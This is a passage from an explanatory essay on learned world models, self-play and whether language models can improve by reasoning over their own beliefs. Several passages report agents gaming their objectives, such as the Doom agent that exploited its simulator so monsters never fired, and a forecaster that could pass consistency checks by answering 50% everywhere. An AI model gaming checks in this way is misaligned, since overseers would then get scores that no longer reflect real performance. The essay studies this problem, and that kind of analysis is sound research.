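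MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester. Real games kept correcting its model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that leaving two counters wins. The search will favour that move, the program will play it, and the opponent will take both counters and win. Training on the recorded loss then lowers the value assigned to the hidden state that follows that move.

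This works best for errors that make a move look too good, because the program then tries it. If the model underrates a good move, the program tends to avoid it and gets no evidence of the mistake. This is one reason MuZero adds random noise to its search. Because of the same problem, KataGo did not explore positions with rings of stones.

The quality of the model also limited how much the search could help. At Go, MuZero kept improving when given 100 times as much search time as in training, and did about as well as it would have with a perfect simulator. On Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested might be because the model was less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's models were poor at evaluating policies unlike the ones that had produced the training data.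 The search can still work if it stays close to familiar play, but then it can't find much that is new.

MuZero used a lot of real experience. Its main Atari result took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye, Liu and colleagues, describes a later version that slightly exceeded the human median after only two hours of play per game, on a smaller set of 26 games. Its scores were far lower than MuZero's, but a robot could collect two hours of experience.

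### Practising inside Dreamer 4

Dreamer, a series of programs from Danijar Hafner and others, relies more heavily on its model than MuZero does. MuZero uses its model to choose moves in a real game, whereas Dreamer's policy practises inside the model, as the four-legged robot's did. Earlier versions kept going back to the real environment for new data, but in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 the task of finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings of other players.

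The recordings came from OpenAI, which had paid people to play and logged about 2,500 hours of video with every key press and mouse movement. The researchers first trained a neural network with about two billion parameters to predict the next frames of video from the previous frames and the player's actions. Next, they trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward function to recognise steps towards a diamond, such as cutting wood or making a pickaxe. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy further inside the simulated video, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

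Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, where reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but completed the full task of finding a diamond in 0.7%. It did better than policies that had only imitated the same recordings, so practice inside the simulator improved its play in the real game.

People also played inside Dreamer 4's simulator, which tested its accuracy more directly. They could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. However, Dreamer 4's simulator could use only about the last ten seconds of play, and it sometimes misrepresented what a player was carrying.

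Most video has no record of what the people in it were trying to do, but it may still help a model learn the effects of actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on Minecraft recordings and hid the actions for all but 100 hours of them, the simulator still responded to actions nearly as accurately as when it had them all. If this held outside Minecraft, a robot could learn how the world generally looks and moves from ordinary video, and would need much less data about its own movements.

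### Genie 3 and its uses in 2026

DeepMind's Genie models go beyond a single game. The first, in 2024, inferred a small set of possible actions from unlabelled video of two-dimensional platform games. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a three-dimensional world from a written description. A person can walk around in this world, which is generated at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes. If they paint a wall and look away, the paint will usually still be there when they look back within a minute. They can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather.

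DeepMind used these worlds to test SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games. In January 2026 it opened a version called Project Genie to some paying customers, limiting each visit to 60 seconds. In February the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3 that produces both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Waymo uses it to expose its driving software to events its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

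Genie 3 has the breadth that an open domain needs, but DeepMind's announcement gave no figures on how often its worlds behave like the real one. The announcement listed several weaknesses, including a small range of actions, difficulty with several independent characters and imperfect copies of real places. Waymo can compare its simulator with recordings from its own cars, at least for ordinary driving. But it has few recordings of rare events, such as encounters with elephants, and those events are the main reason for having the simulator.

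Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn physical laws from their training videos. They trained models on simple animations of moving and colliding balls, for which they knew the correct physics. The models were almost perfect on new videos that resembled the training set, but when a ball moved at a speed outside the training range, they often showed it moving at a speed within that range. Larger models and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a law.

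This is another form of Silver's flat-earth example. A simulator fitted to the books and pictures of a society that believed the earth was flat would contain a flat earth. An agent that sailed far enough inside it would find an edge, and more practice would only make the agent better at avoiding that edge.

### How errors build up

Even a simulator that is right 99% of the time at each step will usually go wrong somewhere in 100 steps. The effect on a plan's predicted value depends on the plan's length. Suppose the simulator goes wrong with probability ε at each step and is worthless from then on, and that every step can earn a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so over H steps the error in the predicted total is at most

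Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≈ εH²/2

with t running from 1 to H. The approximation holds while εH is small. With ε at 0.01, the error is at most 5% of the largest possible total over 10 steps and 22% over 50. Making a plan five times as long can therefore make its total error about twenty times as large.

A planner makes a simulator's errors matter more because it looks for the plan with the highest predicted value. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted value of about 3.2 on average. With a million plans, it will be about 4.9. All of that predicted value is error, and it tends to grow as the planner searches more plans.

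Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured this in a simple version of the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the player scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers fitted a simulator to 10,000 games of random play, then trained an agent entirely inside it. The agent sometimes found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. To make such tricks less reliable, the researchers raised a temperature setting that made the simulator's predictions more random.

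| Temperature of the simulator | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, slightly more than the agent with the nearly perfect simulator score. The agent that did best in the real game had scored less than half as much in its own simulator. Choosing between these agents by simulated score would have meant picking the worst one, and only testing in the real game could show that 1.15 was the right setting.

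### Keeping a simulator honest

Shorter simulated runs leave less time for a model's errors to build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each run in the learned model from a situation the agent had really met, and often stopped after a few steps. They tested the method on a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, which stood in for the real world. It did as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. The agent still has to reach a situation before it can practise from there, so the method reduces the need for real experience but does not remove it.

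Ensembles help a learner avoid situations that its simulator knows little about. Researchers train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use an ensemble to estimate the simulator's uncertainty, u, and subtract it from the predicted reward:

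r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is. If λ is 2, an action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 counts as 2, while a familiar one with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as 6, so the agent takes the familiar action. Penalizing uncertainty also discourages exploration, and it can't catch an error that all the models share. For example, if every model in an ensemble were trained on the flat-earth library, they would all confidently predict that the earth has an edge, and the penalty would not correct them.

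People can also mark out the areas where they don't trust a simulator. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a program to control the 19 magnetic coils that hold the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. They trained it in a simulator based on known physics and designed the rewards to keep it out of conditions that the simulator modelled badly. The program then controlled the real reactor without further training. This partly answers Åarrestad's worry about the beam pipe, though the method depended on physicists who already knew most of the relevant laws and where their simulator was weak.

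Fresh data is the only one of these remedies that can correct an error no one suspects. MuZero got it from every game it played. Collecting it takes hours for a robot and years for a high street, so the objection that learning from the world is slow also applies to the simulator. A good simulator reduces the number of real trials needed, perhaps by a factor of ten as in Janner and colleagues' test, but some are still necessary.

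### When a simulator is good enough for self-play

Self-play requires a more accurate simulator than ordinary practice does, because two players are looking for its mistakes and are rewarded for finding them. If a naval warfare simulator mistakenly let ships pass through a headland, a program trained in it by self-play would learn to use that route on both sides. The games would stay close, and the program's skill would appear to rise.

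Realistic pictures and high simulated scores therefore say little about whether a simulator is good enough. A better measure is the gap between the predicted and real results of a policy π:

gap(π) = V_sim(π) − V_real(π)

Tests should use policies trained inside the simulator, since they have had the most opportunity to exploit it. A small gap between simulated and real scores early in training isn't enough to show that the simulator is reliable, because the gap may grow as the policy improves. In the Doom experiment, policies scored about 1,900 points higher in the simulator than in the actual game at the lowest temperature, and 174 points lower at the best one.

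For some purposes, a simulator only needs to rank policies correctly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a video model to predict which versions of its robot software would do best. The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that the model could predict the versions' relative performance. That is enough to choose between a handful of existing versions, but it doesn't show that the rankings would hold for the thousands of new versions that self-play would generate and select for doing well in the simulator.

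In a tougher test, modelled on the attack on KataGo, researchers could train an agent to find behaviour that scores highly in the simulator but is doubtful according to an ensemble or a physicist, then try the most suspicious cases in reality. If determined attempts found only small gaps between the simulator and reality, researchers would have some reason to trust long training runs. The strongest evidence would be a learner that kept improving in the real world over many rounds of simulated practice, with only a few real trials between rounds. Dreamer 4 showed an improvement in one round, from a fixed set of recordings.

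A simulator of high streets could partly replace real trials. Researchers could fit it to data from towns that have already closed a street to cars, then test its predictions on towns they had left out. There may be only a few dozen suitable towns, so the test would be rough. To test a plan that no town has tried, someone would eventually have to close a street and count the shoppers.

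## The view that a learner can improve its model by thinking

Even if a council can't close a street as an experiment, it can still think harder about what it already knows. A councillor may know that most of the town's shoppers are over seventy and that the plan would move the bus stop half a mile away, without having put the two facts together. Several researchers have suggested that a language model could improve its picture of the world in this way, by working out what its beliefs imply, looking for conflicts among them and training on the results.

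### Amplification and distillation

Christiano described one version of this view in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted the month AlphaGo Zero appeared. He called AlphaGo Zero's tree search "amplification" and the training on its results "distillation". He suggested that the cycle could work outside Go if something else replaced tree search. A model could break a question into parts, answer each one and combine the answers, or keep notes on a problem and "think longer" about it.

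Suppose a council asks whether closing the high street to traffic would hurt the chemist's shop. Three copies of the model might work out how many customers arrive by car, how many of those would walk instead, and how deliveries would get in. A fourth would combine their answers, and training would teach the model to give the combined answer in one step. If the model learned this perfectly in every round, one call would match four calls to the original model after the first round and 1,024 after the fifth.

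However, none of those calls would involve an outside check like the final score in Go. A model that splits a question into parts has only its own answers to those parts to work from. When readers raised this in the comments, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than his general scheme and more likely to be stable.

Yudkowsky argued this point in a critique that MIRI, his research institute, published with Christiano's replies. He imagined a neural network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run it further from there, and repeat. But if the first network stops improving after a while, so will the whole chain, because it has no outside measure of whether it is winning. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think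 for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

### Asking about the premise that matters most

Branwen judges any such scheme by where its improvement comes from, and proposed one that uses both computation and new data. The model builds a large tree of arguments, with a conclusion at the root and layers of premises behind it. It works out at length how these claims affect one another, then checks a single premise with an outside source, such as a person or an experiment. It trains on the tree with the answer filled in, then starts another tree.

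The best premise to send is both uncertain and influential. One measure of this is how far the answer would move the conclusion, C, on average:

shift(X) = P(X) · |P(C | X) − P(C)| + P(not X) · |P(C | not X) − P(C)|

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the conclusion that closing the high street would raise sales. Premise X is that most shoppers come on foot or by bus. Premise Y is that the bus company will keep its current routes.

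| Premise | Probability | Conclusion if true | Conclusion if false | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.038 |

X is a better question for the model than Y. Bad news about the buses in answer to Y would move the conclusion by 0.38, more than either answer about X would, but the chance of bad news is only one in twenty, and good news would hardly move the conclusion.

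The gap is about as wide when measured by how much the decision improves. Suppose a successful closure is worth 1 to the town, a failed one is worth −1, and leaving the street open is worth 0. With no further information, the council should close the street, and its expected gain is 0.2. If it can find out about X first, it will close the street only if the answer is favourable, which raises the expected gain to 0.4. Finding out about Y instead raises it only to 0.228.

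In this scheme, thinking lets the model learn more from each outside fact, which is valuable when getting a fact requires a survey or a year's wait. Branwen expects some of the questions, such as whether a box of nails would beat a bowl of jelly in a fight, to look absurd to the people answering them, because only the model's reasoning would show how much depended on the answer.

The weakness is that every number in the table comes from the model. If it wrongly gave the buses a 100% chance of keeping their routes, the average shift for Y would be 0 and the model would never pose the question. A premise missing from the tree, such as the supermarket on the ring road, has no number to compare.

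### The daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Branwen proposes how a model might find ideas that no one has asked it for. Branwen starts by asking why language models had read so much without making a major discovery. (The mathematical results of 2026 have made this less puzzling, at least in that field.) The essay suggests an explanation: people keep thinking in the background, often about things they weren't working on, whereas a model computes only when prompted.

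The proposed loop picks two items at random from a store of facts. A generator looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared structure or a contradiction, and a critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. High-scoring results go into the store, so the loop can combine three facts by pairing an earlier result with a third fact. A store of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and each new entry adds at least 1,000 more.

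Branwen relies on the model being better at judging ideas than at producing them (a generation–verification gap), just as people find it easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. Nearly all pairs of concepts will produce nothing useful. Based on human thought, Branwen roughly estimates that all this background work might take up to 20 times as much computation as answering users' questions.

The essay offers the loop as an illustration and reports no experiment. The loop's critic seems the most doubtful part, because none of its three scores measures truth. A false idea can be novel, well argued and easy to turn into a testable hypothesis, and once stored, it becomes material for other ideas. A generator that tries thousands of pairs will also tend to find ideas the critic overrates, much as a planner finds the errors in a simulator. Branwen calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial"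 and suggests that an outside source might need to review the results before the program saves them.

### Checking implications and alternatives

A model can also check its existing beliefs for faults. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to A, that a supermarket will open on the ring road next year, and a probability of 0.8 to B, that sales on the high street will fall, given A. The probability of both is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the probability of B must be at least 0.56. But when asked about B directly, the model gives 0.4.

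At least one of these figures is wrong, and the check doesn't show which. The model could make them consistent by raising B to 0.56, lowering A to 0.5, lowering the chance of B given A to about 0.57, or making smaller changes to all three. To choose well, it would have to know where each figure came from. If the figure for A came from a planning notice and the 0.4 was a guess, the model should revise the 0.4.

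Checking alternatives is different, because consistent beliefs can still rest on too few possibilities. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that closing a street to cars raises sales. It then receives a report that sales rose in a town that had closed one. The model gives such a rise a probability of 0.8 if closures work and 0.2 if they don't, so its probability for the claim increases to 0.8.

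Later it thinks of a rival explanation, that closures do nothing and sales rose because a large employer had moved to the area. The rival predicts the rise equally well. If the model gives it half of the probability it had set aside for closures not working, the same evidence takes the original hypothesis only to 0.62:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.62

If the rival took all that remaining probability, the evidence would leave the hypothesis at 0.5, where it started. The model has received no new data about the town, but its new estimate is better because the first one ignored a plausible explanation. It also has a reason to look up sales in nearby towns that kept their streets open.

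To run such checks on a large scale, a system would need several things:

- beliefs that someone can elicit, so that the model's answer doesn't depend on the wording of the question
- a generator of implications, to find the statements worth comparing
- reliable inference, because a faulty step can make a sound belief look wrong
- a generator of rival explanations
- a way to locate the fault when beliefs conflict
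- outside facts for cases where two sets of beliefs are equally coherent
- an update that carries through to related beliefs, so that fixing one conflict doesn't create others.

### Training a model on what its statements imply

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these parts. It builds on the observation that language models are often better at relating statements to each other than at judging them one at a time. A model that can't give Charlie Chaplin's age at death may work it out if the prompt includes the years of his birth and death.

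In the unsupervised version of their method, the model writes a set of statements, called seeds. For each seed, it writes statements that the seed would imply and others that would contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. The program then looks for the most probable way to label each statement in the group true or false, given that a true seed must have true implications and false contradictions. Finally, the model trains on the results.

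Suppose the seed statement is that Meiji was the last emperor of Japan, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.6. The model assigns 0.3 to an implication, that Japan has had no emperor since Meiji died in 1912, and 0.9 to a contradiction, that Hirohito was emperor during the Second World War. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradiction true, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The second product is larger, so the program marks the seed false even though the model initially gave it a probability of 0.6.

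This is a way to find the fault, by favoring the beliefs the model is most confident in. But multiplying the ratings treats them as independent, and the same mistake may affect several of them. A seed rated at 0.9 would be rejected if it had ten implications rated at 0.4 each, even if a single misunderstanding had lowered all ten ratings.

The researchers tested the method with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things.

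| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with four examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| The model's own statements only | 80.0% |
| Statements, implications and contradictions | 83.5% |
| The same without the consistency step | 77.5% |

The consistency step added six points. It is harder to tell whether the implications themselves helped, because the difference between the second and third rows is within the variation between training runs. A further test used 250 pairs of opposed claims, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The untrained model accepted both claims 34.4% of the time. The full method reduced this to 19.2%, but training on the model's own statements alone reduced it to 20.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on statements the model was already fairly sure about.

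Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method improves the model's answer to a question if two conditions hold. The model must answer related questions correctly at least 80% of the time, and seeing a correct related answer must on average raise its chance of getting the new question right by at least a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. This rise makes up for the cases in which the related answer is wrong. The proof therefore covers areas where the model is already mostly right.

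### Forecasts that contradict each other

These checks suit forecasting because no one can look up the right answer yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1. Another, used in the supermarket example, is that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B).

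They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 1 on 58% of the questions taken from forecasting websites. The researchers counted only errors at least as large as giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The model also gave inconsistent answers to 56% of questions when the researchers reworded them, so it often failed the first requirement, which is to have a settled belief to check.

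More consistent models also made better forecasts. Across the models, total inconsistency correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities correlated most strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71, while the figures for the rule about opposites were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the reason is that better models tend to be better at everything. Errors on a general knowledge test correlated with forecasting error almost as strongly as total inconsistency did, at 0.55 and 0.38.

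A stronger test is whether making a model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaces inconsistent forecasts with the consistent ones a trader would use to exploit them. Given 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, it moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55. It changes both because it has no information about which was wrong. When the researchers applied the program to GPT-4o mini, the model's forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program applied, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

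The paper mentions a possible AlphaZero-style loop in which a model trains on its own corrected forecasts, but warns that the model could learn to pass the checks without learning to forecast. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording. The researchers suggest using an adversary to look for checks the model will fail, since passing a wide variety of them should be difficult without a consistent world model.

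### Labels that predict one another

Coherence has worked much better as a way of drawing out something a model has already learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label large sets of examples without any correct answers to learn from. The labels might mark each solution to a maths problem as right or wrong. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

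U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The sum measures how well the model predicts each label from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked right, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the method could score well by marking everything right, because each label would then be easy to predict from the rest.

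The search starts with eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions this causes, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. The model then trains on the finished labels.

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues were suspicious, so they ran the method again on files without any correct labels, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code. On maths solutions and common misconceptions, the method matched training on the correct labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on labels from crowd workers. When the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, it was right 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It did about as well overall as an assistant trained on human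 labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all of them together. Suppose, in their example, that 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and the rest never have it on either. On burgers, the rest split evenly between mustard and other sauces. On chips, they split evenly between ketchup and other sauces. Mustard is then more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on chips by the same margin. A model that answers each question separately would therefore choose mustard and ketchup, but that pair has a joint probability of only 17.5%. The most coherent pair is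 mayonnaise on both, at 30%.

On this account, the missing supervision comes from the text the model originally trained on. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a family of methods that favour simple sets of answers, starting with the model that most closely matches the source of the correct answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy. A large pre-trained model is usually the closest one available. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that their method matched correct labels on common misconceptions with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with an 8-billion-parameter one.

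It also explains when the method should fail. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because nothing in its training connected mentioning the sun with a poem's quality.

These methods can likewise pick up a more prominent pattern instead of truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website better by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy. In other tests, the researchers added exclamation marks to one of two maths solutions,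 or a remark that some character agreed with it, and the more noticeable of these features reduced accuracy.

The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as they might in a search for rare malicious code. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, only partly helped. Labels can therefore be coherent because they follow some concept the model has learned well, which may not be truth.

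### Whether a correction reaches related beliefs

When a model finds and corrects a mistake, the correction should change other beliefs too. If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. The RippleEdits benchmark tests this with edits to single facts and questions about their consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods that each made 100 edits to a model's weights.

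| Method | The new fact under another name | Logical consequences | Chains that start from the new fact | Chains that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 21.0% | 48.2% | 0% |
| SUIT | 100% | 25.7% | 49.7% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 13.1% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0% |

A chain that starts from the new fact might lead to the tower's country. Another might end at the new fact, going from the tower's designer to his most famous structure and then to where it stands. Logical consequences are facts that the edit implies. For example, if an edit gives a woman a new brother, she should also become his sister. AlphaEdit and SUIT stored the new fact perfectly but got at most about a quarter of its logical consequences right.

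These figures are rough, because the benchmark has logic questions for only some of the edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. They got 33% and 50% of the logic questions right, but those questions covered only nine and eight edited facts. Some scores on the benchmark may also be too high, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer certain questions just by copying the edited fact.

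*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models do better when a new fact is in the prompt than when it is in the weights. This suggests that a model can work out many of a fact's consequences while reading it, but doesn't do so when it only trains on it. A natural remedy is to have the model write out the consequences, then train it on both the fact and those consequences, which is another use of deductive closure training.

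Akyürek and colleagues tried this on questions that require a model to combine a new fact with something it already knows. With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after ordinary training and 30.0% after training on implications. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

They also tested the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned who a celebrity's mother is can't name the mother's child. Training on implications raised accuracy on the reversed question from 2.2% to 48.3%, but lowered accuracy on the original question from 95.3% to 87.9%. On reversed descriptions of people, accuracy reached only 10.7% and 15.7%. The method covers one step of implications, and only those the model writes down.

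### Coherent but false beliefs

The main objection to the view that a learner can improve its model by thinking is that its beliefs could become perfectly consistent but false. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that in fields where a system can observe little, more coherent explanations may even be less connected to the facts. If so, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

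Deductive closure training could make a model worse in this way. Suppose the model had rated the claim about Meiji at 0.9, but the implication and the contradiction at only 0.6 each. Keeping the seed then gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216, and rejecting it gives at most 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The program would keep the false seed and train the model to deny that Hirohito was emperor during the war. Training would also remove the conflict that might have alerted a user to the mistake.

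The best reply is that a false belief has to fit with the model's other beliefs, most of which ultimately come from people's observations. Denying Hirohito's reign would also require explaining away Japan's surrender broadcast, decades of newspapers and the emperors who came after him. A novel can be internally consistent and still conflict with records like these. Qiu and colleagues' theory supports this reply, since they maximise coherence according to a model that has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

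The protection this gives depends on whether the model's mistakes are independent. If a model checks a claim against five others, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five came from the same textbook, and so are right or wrong together, the figure is still 80%. Thinking should therefore be good at removing isolated errors in well-documented subjects, but much worse at removing errors that many sources share.

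Silver's flat-earth society is the extreme case. Even if the model had read the ships' star records, far more of the text it had read would support a flat earth. A method that chose the most probable consistent set of beliefs might well dismiss the star records as mistakes. To do better, the model would have to notice that the records all differed from flat-earth predictions in the same direction, and think of a round earth as an explanation.

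The model could then request an outside fact, such as a shadow measurement. But the argument tree favours uncertain premises, and this model would assign a very high probability to the earth being flat. It would therefore have to use a few of its requests to test premises it rated as almost certain, much as AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its search.

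## The view that a closed loop cannot add knowledge of the world

Once a model obtains a shadow measurement from outside, it is no longer running a closed loop. Sceptics of self-play argue that the model can learn something new about the earth only from this step. They reason that everything it wrote earlier came from what it had already read, so training on that writing can only rearrange the material.

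### The data processing inequality

Information theory has an exact version of this argument. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let W be a fact about the world, X the text that people have written about it, and Y whatever a model produces from that text. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

This is the data processing inequality. Whatever method turns X into Y, the result can't contain more information about W than X did.

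Suppose W is whether closing the high street in a neighbouring town raised sales there. Both answers are equally likely at first, so learning the answer would give one bit of information. The only evidence is a newspaper report, and reports of this kind are right 90% of the time, so it gives 0.53 bits. A model summarises the report but reverses its conclusion 10% of the time. The summary then matches the truth 82% of the time and gives 0.32 bits. A perfect summary would give the same 0.53 bits as the report, and further perfect summaries would add nothing to that.

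A language model that trains on its own text is in this position relative to its original training data. The essays, arguments and practice questions it generates are all Y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by this reasoning, synthetic data appears to add nothing beyond the model and its original training data, but they dispute the conclusion.

The inequality no longer applies when there is an outside check, because Y then doesn't depend on W only through X. If someone who has seen the town's sales figures marks each summary right or wrong, the marks carry information that wasn't in the newspaper, up to one bit per mark. A proof checker can't do this, because it has no information about the town.

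### A group with no outside contact

The inequality sets a ceiling on what a closed loop can add, but it doesn't show that the loop will make a model worse. A comparison with people suggests that it might. When like-minded people discuss an issue only with one another, their opinions tend to become more extreme, which social psychologists call group polarisation. One cause is pressure to conform, which has no obvious equivalent in a model talking to itself, but another is that the group draws on a limited pool of arguments, as such a model also does.

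Suppose there are five good arguments for closing the high street and five against. Between them, the members of a committee know four of the arguments for and one against, but no single member knows all of these. As they talk, each member hears new arguments, mostly for closure. They leave more confident than they arrived, though the discussion has produced no new information about the shops.

If the same people spent a year alone with a Go board, they would probably end up playing much as other strong players do, because bad moves lose. Nothing similar corrects their opinions about the high street or their use of words, and this lack of correction is why isolated communities develop dialects. A model that trained only on its own conversations could drift in both its opinions and its language. The comparison is weaker for a model trained on much of the internet, which has far more arguments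 to draw on than any committee, but that set of arguments is still fixed and may still favour a wrong answer.

Branwen's objection comes from experience with language models, where the gains from training a model on its own best answers have tended to run out after two or three rounds. One reason Branwen gives is that once a model has learned to write only the answers it rates highly, its ratings no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

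A limit on improvement can still be high, though. Inserting a mistake is easier than finding one, so a model that is poor at spotting mistakes can take a correct proof, insert a mistake and train on finding it. The training data is reliable because the model has a record of where it put the mistake.

### What a limited learner gains from computation

The main reply to the data processing argument relies on the same difference in difficulty. The inequality doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so by its standard anyone who has the rules of Go already has everything that follows from them. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by the same standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

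They make the same point about Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For a program f that transforms x,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. The rules of chess are short and so is a description of AlphaZero's training, so the megabytes in the finished network count as very little information. But someone who can't afford to run the training would learn a lot from the finished network and very little from the description.

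Finzi and colleagues therefore define a measure that takes the learner's computing budget into account. Consider all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes this total smallest:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second is its time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that learner.

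A page filled with the letter A has very little entropy or epiplexity. A page of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while English prose has some of both. An encrypted page of prose looks like coin tosses to anyone who can't break the code, so how much structure there is to learn depends on the learner as well as the data.

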